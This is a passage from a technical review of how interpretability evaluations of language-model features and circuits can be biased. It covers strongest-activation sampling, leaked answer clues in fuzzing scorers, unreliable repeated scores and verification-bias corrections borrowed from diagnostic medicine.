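| Stronger half only | 87% |
| Strongest tenth only | 95% |

The middle row resembles the method in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which takes its firing passages only from the stronger half of a feature's activations.

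Strong and weak activations can come from different kinds of input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for the single entry in a model's list of activations that best represented apostrophes. Apostrophes made up a large share of the tokens that activated it strongly, but they explained very little of its medium and weak activations. A researcher who saw only the strongest examples might have called it an apostrophe detector. A feature from their sparse autoencoder was more consistent. It responded mostly to apostrophes, and its weaker activations included similar tokens such as other punctuation marks.

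Weak activations may be partly noise, which is one defence of testing on strong ones. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' scoring system, wrote in 2024 that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature and are harder to score. They also add less to the autoencoder's reconstruction. These are good reasons to report results separately by strength or to weight passages by activation, but they don't justify describing a test of the strongest activations as a test of the whole feature, especially if a monitoring system will raise an alarm whenever the feature fires, however weakly.

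### Top-and-random scoring

OpenAI's 2023 scoring method, called top-and-random scoring, mixes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for including the strongest passages. Neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain few useful examples. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts, and the team wanted to know how well the method would work if researchers solved that problem. The average of 0.147 for one layer, cited earlier, came from this more lenient score.

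OpenAI's team also calculated scores from random passages alone, and these were much lower. Cunningham and colleagues found the same for sparse autoencoder features. Their features still scored higher than those from other ways of splitting up the activations, especially in early layers, so the choice of passages changed the scores more than the ranking.

However, their random-only scores probably understate how good the explanations are. Each score used only ten passages of 64 tokens, and most features activate strongly so rarely that a random sample of 640 tokens will usually miss their strongest activations. Cunningham and colleagues consider random passages the better test if the sample is large enough. They also used only "random" passages in which the feature's activation varied, so the scores excluded passages where the feature never activated.

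Bai and Ma (2024) report both kinds of score in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*. They built CRATE, a language model whose design encourages sparse activations, and compared its neurons with those of GPT-2-style models of similar depth. The scores appear to be correlations multiplied by 100.

| Layers | GPT-2 style, top-and-random | GPT-2 style, random-only | CRATE, top-and-random | CRATE, random-only |
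|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.95 | 8.05 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 1.37 | 9.1 | 8.43 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 3.14 | 7.96 | 6.36 |
| 12 | 6.34 | 2.67 | 6.8 | 5.12 |

The random-only score was 58% lower than the top-and-random score in the 12-layer GPT-2-style model, but only 25% lower in CRATE. Switching to random-only scoring therefore increased CRATE's lead over GPT-2 from 7% to 92%. Bai and Ma suggest that CRATE's neurons are less likely to activate on irrelevant text, which cannot be tested with strongly activating examples. However, neither of the one-layer models scored lower on random passages.

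The ranking of methods also depended on passage length. On OpenAI's two scores, which use longer passages, sparse autoencoders trained on the small GPT-2-style models did about as well as the original neurons and worse than CRATE. On a score from Anthropic that uses much shorter passages, the autoencoders beat both.

Part of the difference between the two kinds of score comes from how correlation works. Suppose that a simulator's prediction equals the true activation plus an unrelated error. If the activations have a standard deviation of σ and the errors a standard deviation of τ, the correlation between prediction and truth is

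r = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

Adding very strong activations to a test increases σ. With τ = 1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 doubles the correlation from 0.45 to 0.89, although the simulator's errors stay the same size.

Top-and-random scoring is still used. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows Cunningham and colleagues in using five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Studies with human raters often use a narrower test. According to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, most of them show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the explanation fits. This measures only sensitivity for strong activations, so an explanation as broad as "objects" could score very well.

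Researchers can favour strong activations without causing bias if they correct for it. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled images more often if they strongly activated a neuron and seemed to match its explanation, then weighted the results to compensate. This took a thirtieth of the labels that uniform sampling needed to reach about the same accuracy. Top-and-random scoring also favours strong examples, but it doesn't weight the results to correct for this.

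### Explanations written from the strongest examples

The choice of examples can also affect the explanation itself. Paulo and colleagues wrote explanations for more than 500 features from three sets of examples: the strongest activations, a random sample of all passages where the feature fired, and a sample spread across the range of activation strengths. They then scored every explanation on the same kind of test, which used ten passages from each tenth of the activation range and 100 passages where the feature did not fire.

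| Examples used to write the explanation | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spread across strengths | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The medians are close, but the explanations differed more in which passages they classified correctly. Those written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out silent passages and worse at recognising firing ones, especially when the activations were weak.

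One feature fired on "buffer" but also on "buff" and the name "Buffy". The explainer model used the strongest examples to write a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, which had a detection score of 0.74. The explanation written from a wider sample included the other words and scored 0.93. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest passages would not have shown this kind of weakness. If researchers use the strongest examples both to write an explanation and to test it, the test will miss whatever the explanation leaves out.

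A wider sample isn't always better for writing explanations. The food feature described earlier got a much better explanation from its strongest examples, because the random ones confused the explainer model. Explanations written from the strongest examples also scored slightly higher on a text-similarity measure that takes less compute, with a median of 0.70 compared with 0.66 for random ones. But the test should cover the full range of activations, whichever examples the explainer was given.

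Newer scoring methods often do this. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features, describes a fuzzing score that samples firing passages from across the activation range, which fixes the problem of easy positive examples. The negative, non-firing examples are still easy, because they highlight random tokens.

### Silent passages that nearly match

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" would be too broad, but testing it on random silent passages, where the feature doesn't fire, would seldom reveal the mistake. Suppose that "stop" appears in one passage in 300, and the feature fires on a tenth of the passages that contain it. Only 0.3% of silent passages would contain the word, so the explanation would score 99.7% on specificity and almost 100% on balanced accuracy, even though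 nine out of ten passages that fit it don't make the feature fire. If every silent passage in the test contained "stop", specificity would be zero and balanced accuracy 50%.

Tests of medical AI have the same weakness. Pavlou and colleagues note that testing on clear cases of disease and clearly healthy people leaves out conditions that resemble the disease, and so may overstate how well a system would do in a hospital.

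Researchers have proposed several ways to find harder negative examples for features:

- Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for features that add something similar to the autoencoder's reconstruction, and using passages on which those fire. They cite earlier work in which many explanations could not tell such features apart.
- Delisle and Tan test each explanation against up to 50 random silent passages and, separately, against up to 50 on which a similar feature fires but the one under test does not.
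- *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a score based on pairs of passages, one for the feature under test and one for a feature that often fires on the same text. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge model finds that the explanation fits the right passage better.

The last of these also offers a correction that requires no new tests, which is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. In one published set of annotations, 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns", so it would keep only 1/101 of its score. This penalises vague explanations, but it is crude, because two features that respond to the same thing would each lose half their score even if their shared explanation were perfect.

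Difficult negatives create a spectrum problem of their own. A test made up entirely of near misses resembles the referral clinic, where many women without the disease had abnormal smears, and it will make an explanation look less specific than it is on ordinary text. Overall specificity is an average of the two kinds:

specificity = (1 − h) × specificity on ordinary passages + h × specificity on near misses

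where h is the share of silent passages that are near misses. Reporting the two scores separately, as Delisle and Tan do, lets a reader combine them for any value of h. The layout of test passages can affect scores too, since Chen found that 90 of 105 explanations scored higher on stored snippets than on natural text.

### Precision when a feature rarely fires

Small differences in specificity matter so much because, as noted earlier, false alarms far outnumber correct predictions when a feature rarely fires. For an explanation with a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, and a feature that fires on one passage in 10,000, precision is

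(0.85 × 0.0001) / (0.85 × 0.0001 + 0.15 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.06%

About one in 1,800 flagged passages would be right. The next table shows how specific the explanation would have to be for half of them to be right. The last column gives the number of random silent passages a scorer would have to classify without a mistake for a researcher to be 95% confident that the explanation is that specific.

| How often the feature fires | Precision at 85% specificity | Specificity needed for 50% precision | Silent passages needed to confirm it |
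|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.4% | 99.1% | 350 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 3,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 99.99% | 35,000 |

At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection scoring, scoring 35,000 passages would cost about $2 per feature, or about $270,000 for all 131,000 features in one of their larger autoencoders. Confirming such a high specificity is affordable for a few important features but expensive as a routine test.

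Near misses probably cause many of the false alarms. Suppose they make up 0.3% of silent passages, and the scorer wrongly flags 60% of them but only 0.1% of the rest. Specificity is 99.7%, and a test on 100 random silent passages would produce no false alarms about three times out of four. But if sensitivity is 85% and the feature fires on one passage in 10,000, precision is only 3%, and near misses account for almost two thirds of the false alarms. Researchers can search for near misses deliberately, so a few hundred well-chosen passages could reveal most of the problem.

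### Circuits and probes tested on narrow sets of prompts

Researchers who study circuits often test them on one kind of sentence. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard task in which a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced the values of selected features with those from a matching sentence that had a different name, and measured how close the model's output came to its output for that second sentence. They needed fewer replacements with sparse autoencoder features than with a standard mathematical method of splitting up the activations.

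The team ranked the features on 50 prompts from this task, which they chose because it "captures a simple, previously-studied model behaviour". The comparison is fair for that task, since both methods faced the same prompts, but the features might do worse on behaviour that is harder to define.

Adding more prompts from the same template does not solve this. Suppose that a method's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of B, and between prompts within a template with a standard deviation of W. If researchers choose t templates at random and test n prompts in total, spread evenly, the standard error of the average is

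√(B²/t + W²/n)

If B is 10 percentage points and W is 40, fifty prompts from one template give a standard error of 11.5 points, and 5,000 prompts from the same template still give 10. Fifty prompts spread over ten templates give 6.5. A researcher who ignores the differences between templates would calculate 5.7 points for the first test, about half the true figure. The formula assumes that researchers choose templates at random, so it leaves out any bias from choosing an easy one.

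Another way to narrow a test is to keep only the prompts the model answers correctly. This makes sense if the goal is to learn how the model gets right answers, since wrong answers may come from a different process. But the result is little evidence about the model's mistakes. Suppose a proposed circuit reproduces the model's answer on 95% of the prompts the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, the circuit reproduces 84.5% of its answers overall, but a test on only the correct ones would report 95%.

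Ameisen and colleagues' test of their replacement model, described earlier, used this kind of filter along with a limit on confidence. The limit probably lowered the result, but leaving out wrong answers may have raised it if wrong answers are harder to reproduce. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain.

Researchers can also leave out ambiguous cases. When Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often paid raters mislabel images, they used five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". Nine people rated each of 300 images, and about 13% of their labels were wrong. The error rate would probably be higher for vaguer concepts, which many neurons have.

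The same choice would affect a probe for harmful requests. Suppose annotators agree on 800 of 1,000 requests, and the probe is right on 97% of those but only 70% of the other 200, taking the majority's label as the truth. Leaving out the disputed requests raises its accuracy from 91.6% to 97%. Disputed requests differ from unreadable test results because the probe gives a clear answer and the reference standard is uncertain. Pavlou and colleagues suggest a table with three rows and three columns for studies in which both the test and the reference standard can be inconclusive. A probe that always gives an answer would need only two rows and three columns, and the third column would show how many disputed requests it flags.

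## When the score itself is unreliable

A team could score every component on a representative sample of inputs and still get a misleading result if the scoring is faulty. When medical researchers evaluate a diagnostic test, they guard against one such fault by having the person who reads the test and the person who applies the reference standard work without knowing each other's results. A radiologist who knows that a biopsy found cancer will look harder at a faint shadow, and a pathologist who knows that the scan was positive may call a doubtful slide cancerous.

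The invented test from earlier flags 80 of 100 people with a disease and 90 of 900 without it. Suppose the doctors applying the reference standard know the test result, and change their verdict to match it in half of the 110 cases where the two disagree. Ten of the 20 missed cases then count as healthy, and 45 of the 90 false alarms count as diseased. Apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 93% (125 of 135), and apparent precision from 47% to 74% (125 of 170).

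Outside knowledge can also make a test look worse. In the study of cervical smears, pathologists at the referral clinic raised more false alarms when they knew the women's histories.

Researchers score an explanation against activations that a computer records, so nobody's expectations can influence the reference standard. But the scorer may be able to work out the right answer from something other than the explanation.

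### Test items that give away the answer

Chen tested how well simple rules could do a fuzzing scorer's task using only the marks on the tokens, without the explanation or the words. The test used 1,001 scoring runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A rule that counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that originally scored the runs.

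The rule works because the software marks the two kinds of passage differently. If the feature fires in a passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the strongest one there. If the feature doesn't fire, the software marks randomly chosen tokens. It marks as many as the average number of tokens on which the feature fires at all in passages where it does fire, rounded up. Suppose a feature usually fires on four tokens, with strengths of 10, 2, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches the 30% threshold, so a passage where the feature fires gets one mark, while a passage where it doesn't gets four. In the stored runs, passages where the feature fired had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6.

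The counting rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. Chen gives the rule n, which the software calculates from the true activations and the scorer never sees. The 0.969 therefore measures how much someone who knows n can learn from the marks, which is more than a scorer could easily learn. A second rule, which estimates n as the largest number of marks on any passage in the run, scored 0.905. Chen devised this rule after seeing the first results, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. It also did better than the language models on features from the newer model Gemma 2 2B (0.837 compared with 0.794), but with only 27 runs, the difference could be due to chance.

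The position of the marks is another clue. Neuronpedia cuts each firing passage in the GPT-2 data to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. The rule "yes if the ninth token has a mark" scored 0.979. Part of that score comes from the software reusing one random seed, which puts the marks on silent passages in the same places each time. If the positions were randomised anew each time, the rule would score 0.880. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in a silent passage, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978.

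Chen also derives the highest balanced accuracy that any rule can reach from the marks alone:

maximum = ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on firing passages and those on silent ones. It is the largest difference, across all sets of mark patterns, in how often the two kinds of passage have a pattern in the set. If 95% of firing passages and 5% of silent ones have a single mark, and no set gives a larger difference, TV is 0.9 and the maximum is 0.95. If the marks follow the same distribution in both, TV is zero and no rule can beat guessing.

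Simulation scores have a related weakness. In OpenAI's top-and-random tests, a simulator can get credit for predicting which passages are active without knowing which tokens matter. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and true activations within passages, and r_b is the correlation between their passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token its passage's true average scores exactly η. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, and GPT-4, the simulator in OpenAI's project, scored 0.160. A predictor that gives 1 for the first five passages in each released file and 0 for the rest scored 0.227, because the files list the strongest passages first.

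GPT-4 did not see that order, so it could not have used it. Credit for choosing the right passages can also be fair, since a good explanation should help a reader recognise them. But a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score depends on finding the right tokens.

### Whether the clues changed published results

A scorer may not use a clue that is present in the data. Chen found that one of the two main scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked. The other, Llama 3.1 70B, showed a difference of only about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Neither appeared to use the number of marks.

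Chen then removed the clues by giving each silent passage the marks from a firing passage of the same length. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama's changed by only 0.001, so the clues don't seem to have inflated Llama's score. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the clues, although a quarter of its replies were malformed and Chen could compare only 386 of the 500 features.

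Even a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule can match it without using the explanation. Chen proposes that the scorer should beat every such rule on the same items, and should stop beating them when given an explanation of a different feature. Jev, a commercial decision model, met this standard on passages cut from ordinary text at random positions. Its average correlation with the true activations was 0.331 using the real explanations and 0.013 using swapped ones.

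Chen's results do not show that published rankings are wrong. In a test planned in advance, Jev scored 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages and on ordinary text. The stored-passage scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ordinary-text scores and of 0.51 with the strength of the position clue, so the ranking reflected the features more than the clue. Chen also looked at a published comparison of two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, in which the larger one led by 0.03. The counting rule did slightly worse on the larger autoencoder, so a scorer that relied on the number of marks would have narrowed the lead.

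This evidence is limited. When Chen added an artificial clue to some of the features, the ranking test did not detect harm in any of 200 trials. But the clue raised scores without changing their order much, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering. The larger autoencoder's lead also did not appear with Llama, with or without the clues.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also test a score by applying it where there should be little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. They explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations using fuzzing.

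For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the random copies' scores overlapped with the trained model's. The gap was wider for small models, and an earlier study of single-layer models had found a clear difference. When the team replaced the trained model's input with fresh random noise at every token, scores fell almost to chance, so the method can detect when there is no pattern at all.

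The explanations for the random models could still be correct. A random network processes real text, and it gives the same token the same starting vector each time. Features from the random models tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, which makes them easy to describe correctly. Only the trained models had features that fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. A high score is therefore good evidence that an explanation predicts when a feature fires, but poor evidence that the model learned the concept during training.

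Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The encoder (W₁) determines when a feature fires, and the decoder (W₂) determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version, the team started each feature's decoder direction at random and let training move it only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Features in this version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 in a normally trained autoencoder.

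This test is less severe than it may seem. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Explanation scores also depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder was free to learn.

A stricter version fixed the encoder at random values, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. But a scorer that guessed at random would almost never get more than 70 of 100 passages right, so many of these features must follow patterns that a language model can describe, even though nobody trained the encoder to find them. A published score is easier to interpret alongside the score that the same procedure gives a random baseline like this one.

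### Scores that change when the test is repeated

Van der Ben and colleagues studied how much a feature's score changes for reasons unrelated to the feature. They used about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They tried four text collections, five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated each feature most, two explainer models, and four wordings of each explanation.

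They calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation's concept, and the score measures whether the feature's strongest activations occur in the passages that clearly express it.

The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between features and σ_w² is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time it is scored, and the team treats anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the features show no detectable stable difference. Each cell gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

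| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a feature for computer code can behave differently on Wikipedia. This does not explain variation between random draws from the same collection. On Pythia-160M, the ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw had, on average, fewer than one feature in common with the top ten in another. Chance would produce an overlap of about 0.4. For fuzzing scores, the overlap was about two. When the explanations were reworded, about nine of the top ten detection features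 remained in the top ten.

One feature had almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that two explanations are similar therefore does not replace repeating the test.

Three details suggest caution about how far these results apply elsewhere:

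- Each detection score used ten firing and ten silent passages, so a different answer on one passage moves the score by 0.05. That is about as large as the standard deviation between features (0.056). Many features must have tied, which makes a list of the top ten partly arbitrary.
- Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported medians of about 0.75. Features that all score near chance cannot differ reliably.
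- The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. The same five draws came in the same order on Apertus-8B, with similar averages. Something about the draws themselves must have shifted every feature's score, perhaps a shared random seed that chose the same positions from each feature's list of passages. The team's formula counts such shifts as noise, although they would not change the ranking within a draw.

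The third problem cannot explain the poor overlap between top-ten lists, because a shift that affects all features equally leaves the lists unchanged.

Average scores can be much more stable than individual ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The average explanation score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Most of this stability comes from averaging, because independent errors largely cancel. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.056, the average of 250 has a standard error of about 0.0035.

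But a stable average may not distinguish between similar designs. When Chanin trained four variants of one type of autoencoder three times each, the differences between training runs and between stages of training were larger than the differences between variants. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the autoencoder's design accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of their eight combinations of score and model, and 15% in the eighth. These shares are approximate, but a difference between two papers' scores could easily come from their choice of text or passages.

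### Choosing features by a noisy score

Features with the highest scores tend to have been lucky as well as good, so their scores usually fall when someone repeats the test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose feature i has the following score on draw j:

x_ij = μ + t_i + e_ij

The average over all features is μ, t_i is the feature's stable difference from that average, and e_ij is noise. If the noise is independent of t_i and of the noise in other draws, the covariance between two scores for the same feature is σ_b². Each score has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w². The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance, which is ρ. Therefore

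expected retest score = μ + ρ(x − μ)

Detection scores on Pythia-160M averaged about 0.62 and had a reliability of 0.178 across draws. A feature picked for scoring 0.90 would therefore be expected to score 0.62 + 0.178 × 0.28 = 0.67 on another draw, losing 82% of its lead over the average. A score of 0.90 would be very unusual in these data, since it is about five standard deviations above the average. If the scores were normally distributed, the best ten of 250 features would average about 0.74 on the first draw and about 0.64 on another.

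The formula assumes that both draws have the same average and spread, and that people chose the feature only because of its score. It is linear, which is exact for normally distributed scores and approximate otherwise. Each draw also produced a new explanation, so the calculation predicts the result of repeating the whole procedure. Reliability might be higher if the explanation stayed the same and only the test passages changed.

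This affects some results described earlier. The 300 neurons chosen for their high scores in OpenAI's project scored much lower on a new test, but some of that drop would be expected even if the new test were no harder.

The simplest remedy is to select features on one set of passages and report their scores on another, which must exclude any passages given to the explainer model. This adds little work, because only the selected features need a second test. The same precaution applies to choosing the best of several explanations for a feature. Chen split the test passages for 49 features into random halves, and the best explanation differed between the halves for between 25% and 31% of the features.

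Researchers can also average several draws before choosing. The average of m independent draws has a reliability of

ρ_m = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.178, five draws would raise reliability to 0.52, and 14 would raise it to 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues consider good. Neither remedy helps with an error that repeats in every draw. A second set of fuzzing passages with the same flaw in its marks would reveal the answers just as the first did.

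### When the reference standard is wrong

Mistakes in the reference standard can also make a good test look bad. Suppose the reference standard has a sensitivity of Se_R and a specificity of Sp_R, and that its errors are independent of the test's errors among people with the same true status. If p is the prevalence and Se and Sp are the test's true sensitivity and specificity, then

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] / [p × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)]

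The invented test from earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the prevalence is 10%. If the reference standard is 90% sensitive and 98% specific, it labels 108 of 1,000 people as diseased, 18 of whom are healthy. The test flags about 74 of the 108, so its sensitivity appears to be 68%. Even a perfect test would appear to be only 83% sensitive, because it would correctly leave the 18 healthy people unflagged.

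Rare conditions make this worse, since a small error rate among many healthy people produces many false labels. In the earlier example, a feature fires on 400 of the 1,000 passages that mention dogs. If a language model also wrongly labels 1% of the other 99,000 passages as mentions, the feature's sensitivity appears to be 20% (401 of 1,990) instead of 40%.

Errors that the test and the reference standard share have the opposite effect. Suppose the labelling model adds no false mentions but overlooks 400 of the 600 that the feature missed, perhaps because both do badly on unusual breeds. The feature then appears to catch 400 of 600 labelled mentions, or 67%.

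Shared errors are a particular risk when one language model does several jobs in an evaluation. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same model to reword explanations and to score them, and they warn that this may have made the scores look too stable. When a different model reworded the explanations for Pythia-160M, the reliability of purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while the reliability of detection rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.87.

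Errors in the reference standard matter most when people or language models judge whether a passage contains a concept, or whether a component does what its explanation claims. They matter much less when the standard is a recorded activation.

### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

If no reference standard is good enough, statisticians can sometimes estimate accuracy from the way several imperfect tests agree and disagree. A latent class model treats the true status as an unobserved variable with two values. For three tests, the probability that all of them are positive is

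P(+++) = p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

Each of the other seven patterns of results has a similar equation. The statistician looks for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best match how often each pattern occurs.

The data must contain enough information to determine these values. Two tests on one group produce four patterns of results, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence). Three tests provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Two tests can also be enough if researchers use them in two groups with different prevalences, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. This requires each test to be equally accurate in both groups, which is often untrue, as the discussion of spectrum bias showed.

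The basic model also assumes that the tests make independent errors among cases with the same true status. With three tests on one group, estimating accuracy uses all the available information, leaving none to check this assumption. The statistician must also assume that the tests are better than guessing, because swapping the labels "diseased" and "healthy" would fit the data equally well.

Researchers could apply the same method to labels from three language models, but its assumption that the models' errors are independent would often be wrong. The models are trained on similar text and may all mislabel the same passages. Three models that always agree would each appear to be 100% accurate, even if all three missed every mention of a spaniel. Researchers are more likely to find such errors by carefully labelling a small random sample of passages themselves than by adding a fourth model.

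## Corrections when the reason for leaving cases out is known

Researchers can often correct the bias from partial coverage if they know why some cases were never checked against the reference standard. Medical statisticians have several methods for this, which all depend on the same two conditions. Doctors can rarely guarantee either condition, but interpretability researchers can usually meet both by choosing at random which passages to label.

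### Two conditions

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, distinguishes three situations:

- Disease status is missing completely at random if the choice of whom to check has nothing to do with the patients.
- It is missing at random if the choice depends only on information that the researchers recorded, such as the test result.
- It is "nonignorable" if the choice also depends on something unrecorded that is related to the disease.

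Most corrections require the data to be missing at random. As before, T is the test result, D is the true status, and V is 1 for cases that someone checked. If X stands for any other recorded information, the condition is

P(V = 1 | T, X, D) = P(V = 1 | T, X)

Among patients with the same test result and the same recorded details, doctors must be as likely to check those with the disease as those without it. The checked patients can then represent the unchecked ones. Nobody can confirm this condition from the study's own data because, as de Groot and colleagues point out, it concerns information nobody observed.

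The other condition, which statisticians call positivity, is that every kind of case has some chance of being checked:

P(V = 1 | T, X) > 0

The PET scans for cancer of the oesophagus do not meet this condition. Doctors cannot biopsy a patient whose scan shows no hotspots, so no formula can recover the number of tumours the scan missed. A researcher who reads only the passages on which a feature fires has the same problem.

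### Completing the table

Begg and Greenes published the best-known correction in 1983. It estimates what the full table would have looked like if everyone had been checked:

1. For each test result, find the share of checked cases that have the disease.
2. Multiply that share by the total number of cases with that result, including the unchecked ones.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed table.

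Suppose n₁ cases test positive and n₀ test negative. Among the checked positives, s₁ have the disease and r₁ do not, and s₀ and r₀ are the same counts for the checked negatives. Then

sensitivity = [n₁ × s₁/(s₁ + r₁)] / [n₁ × s₁/(s₁ + r₁) + n₀ × s₀/(s₀ + r₀)]

This is Bayes' rule with observed shares in place of probabilities. It works because those shares are unbiased when the choice of which cases to check depends only on the test result.

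In the earlier example of 100,000 passages, a feature fires on 500, and 400 of those mention dogs. The researcher also labelled 995 of the 99,500 silent passages and found six mentions. Calculated directly from the labelled passages, sensitivity was 98.5%. The correction scales up the six:

missed mentions = 99,500 × 6/995 = 600

sensitivity = 400 / (400 + 600) = 40%

That is the true figure. The corrected specificity is 99.9%, which is also right.

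Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer by a different route. If πᵢ is the probability that someone checks case i, each checked case stands for 1/πᵢ cases:

sensitivity = (Σ TᵢVᵢDᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ VᵢDᵢ/πᵢ)

The researcher labelled every passage on which the feature fires, so each of these has a weight of 1. Each labelled passage on which it does not fire has a weight of 100. Sensitivity is therefore (400 × 1) / (400 × 1 + 6 × 100), or 40%.

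The two methods can disagree when checking depends on many recorded details. Completing the table then requires a model of who has the disease, while weighting requires a model of who gets checked, and either model may be wrong. Arifin and Yusof (2022) give the formulas side by side in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*.

The correction removes the bias, but an estimate based on six passages is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for a count of six runs from about 2.2 to 13.1. Multiplying by 100 gives 220 to 1,310 missed mentions, so the sensitivity could be from 23% to 65%.

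Smaller samples make the correction less reliable. If the researcher had labelled only 100 silent passages, more than half of the possible samples would contain no mentions of dogs, and with any of those samples both methods would give a corrected sensitivity of 100%.

### Filling in the missing labels

Multiple imputation fills in each missing verdict with a plausible guess, and does this several times to show how uncertain the guesses are. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe the steps for a screening study:

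1. Using only the people who were checked, fit a model that predicts disease from the test results.
2. For each unchecked person, calculate the probability of disease and draw a yes or no at random with that probability.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed data.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

Statisticians then combine two sources of uncertainty. If W is the average variance within the completed data sets, B is the variance between them, and m is the number of data sets, then

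total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

In the dog example, each unlabelled silent passage would become a mention with probability 6/995, or about 0.6%, which again gives about 600 missed mentions.

The 0.6% is itself uncertain, so it also has to vary from round to round. If every round uses exactly 0.6%, the rounds differ only through random sampling, and the formula gives a range of about 36% to 44%, which is far too narrow.

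Imputation's advantage is that it can use many recorded details at once, but it does not seem to be more accurate in simple cases. According to Alonzo, Harel and Zhou reported in 2006 that imputation beat Begg and Greenes' method, but de Groot's team later found errors in Harel and Zhou's calculations. In a new comparison, the two methods gave similar results when the reason for the missing data was simple, and imputation was recommended when the reason was complicated or unknown.

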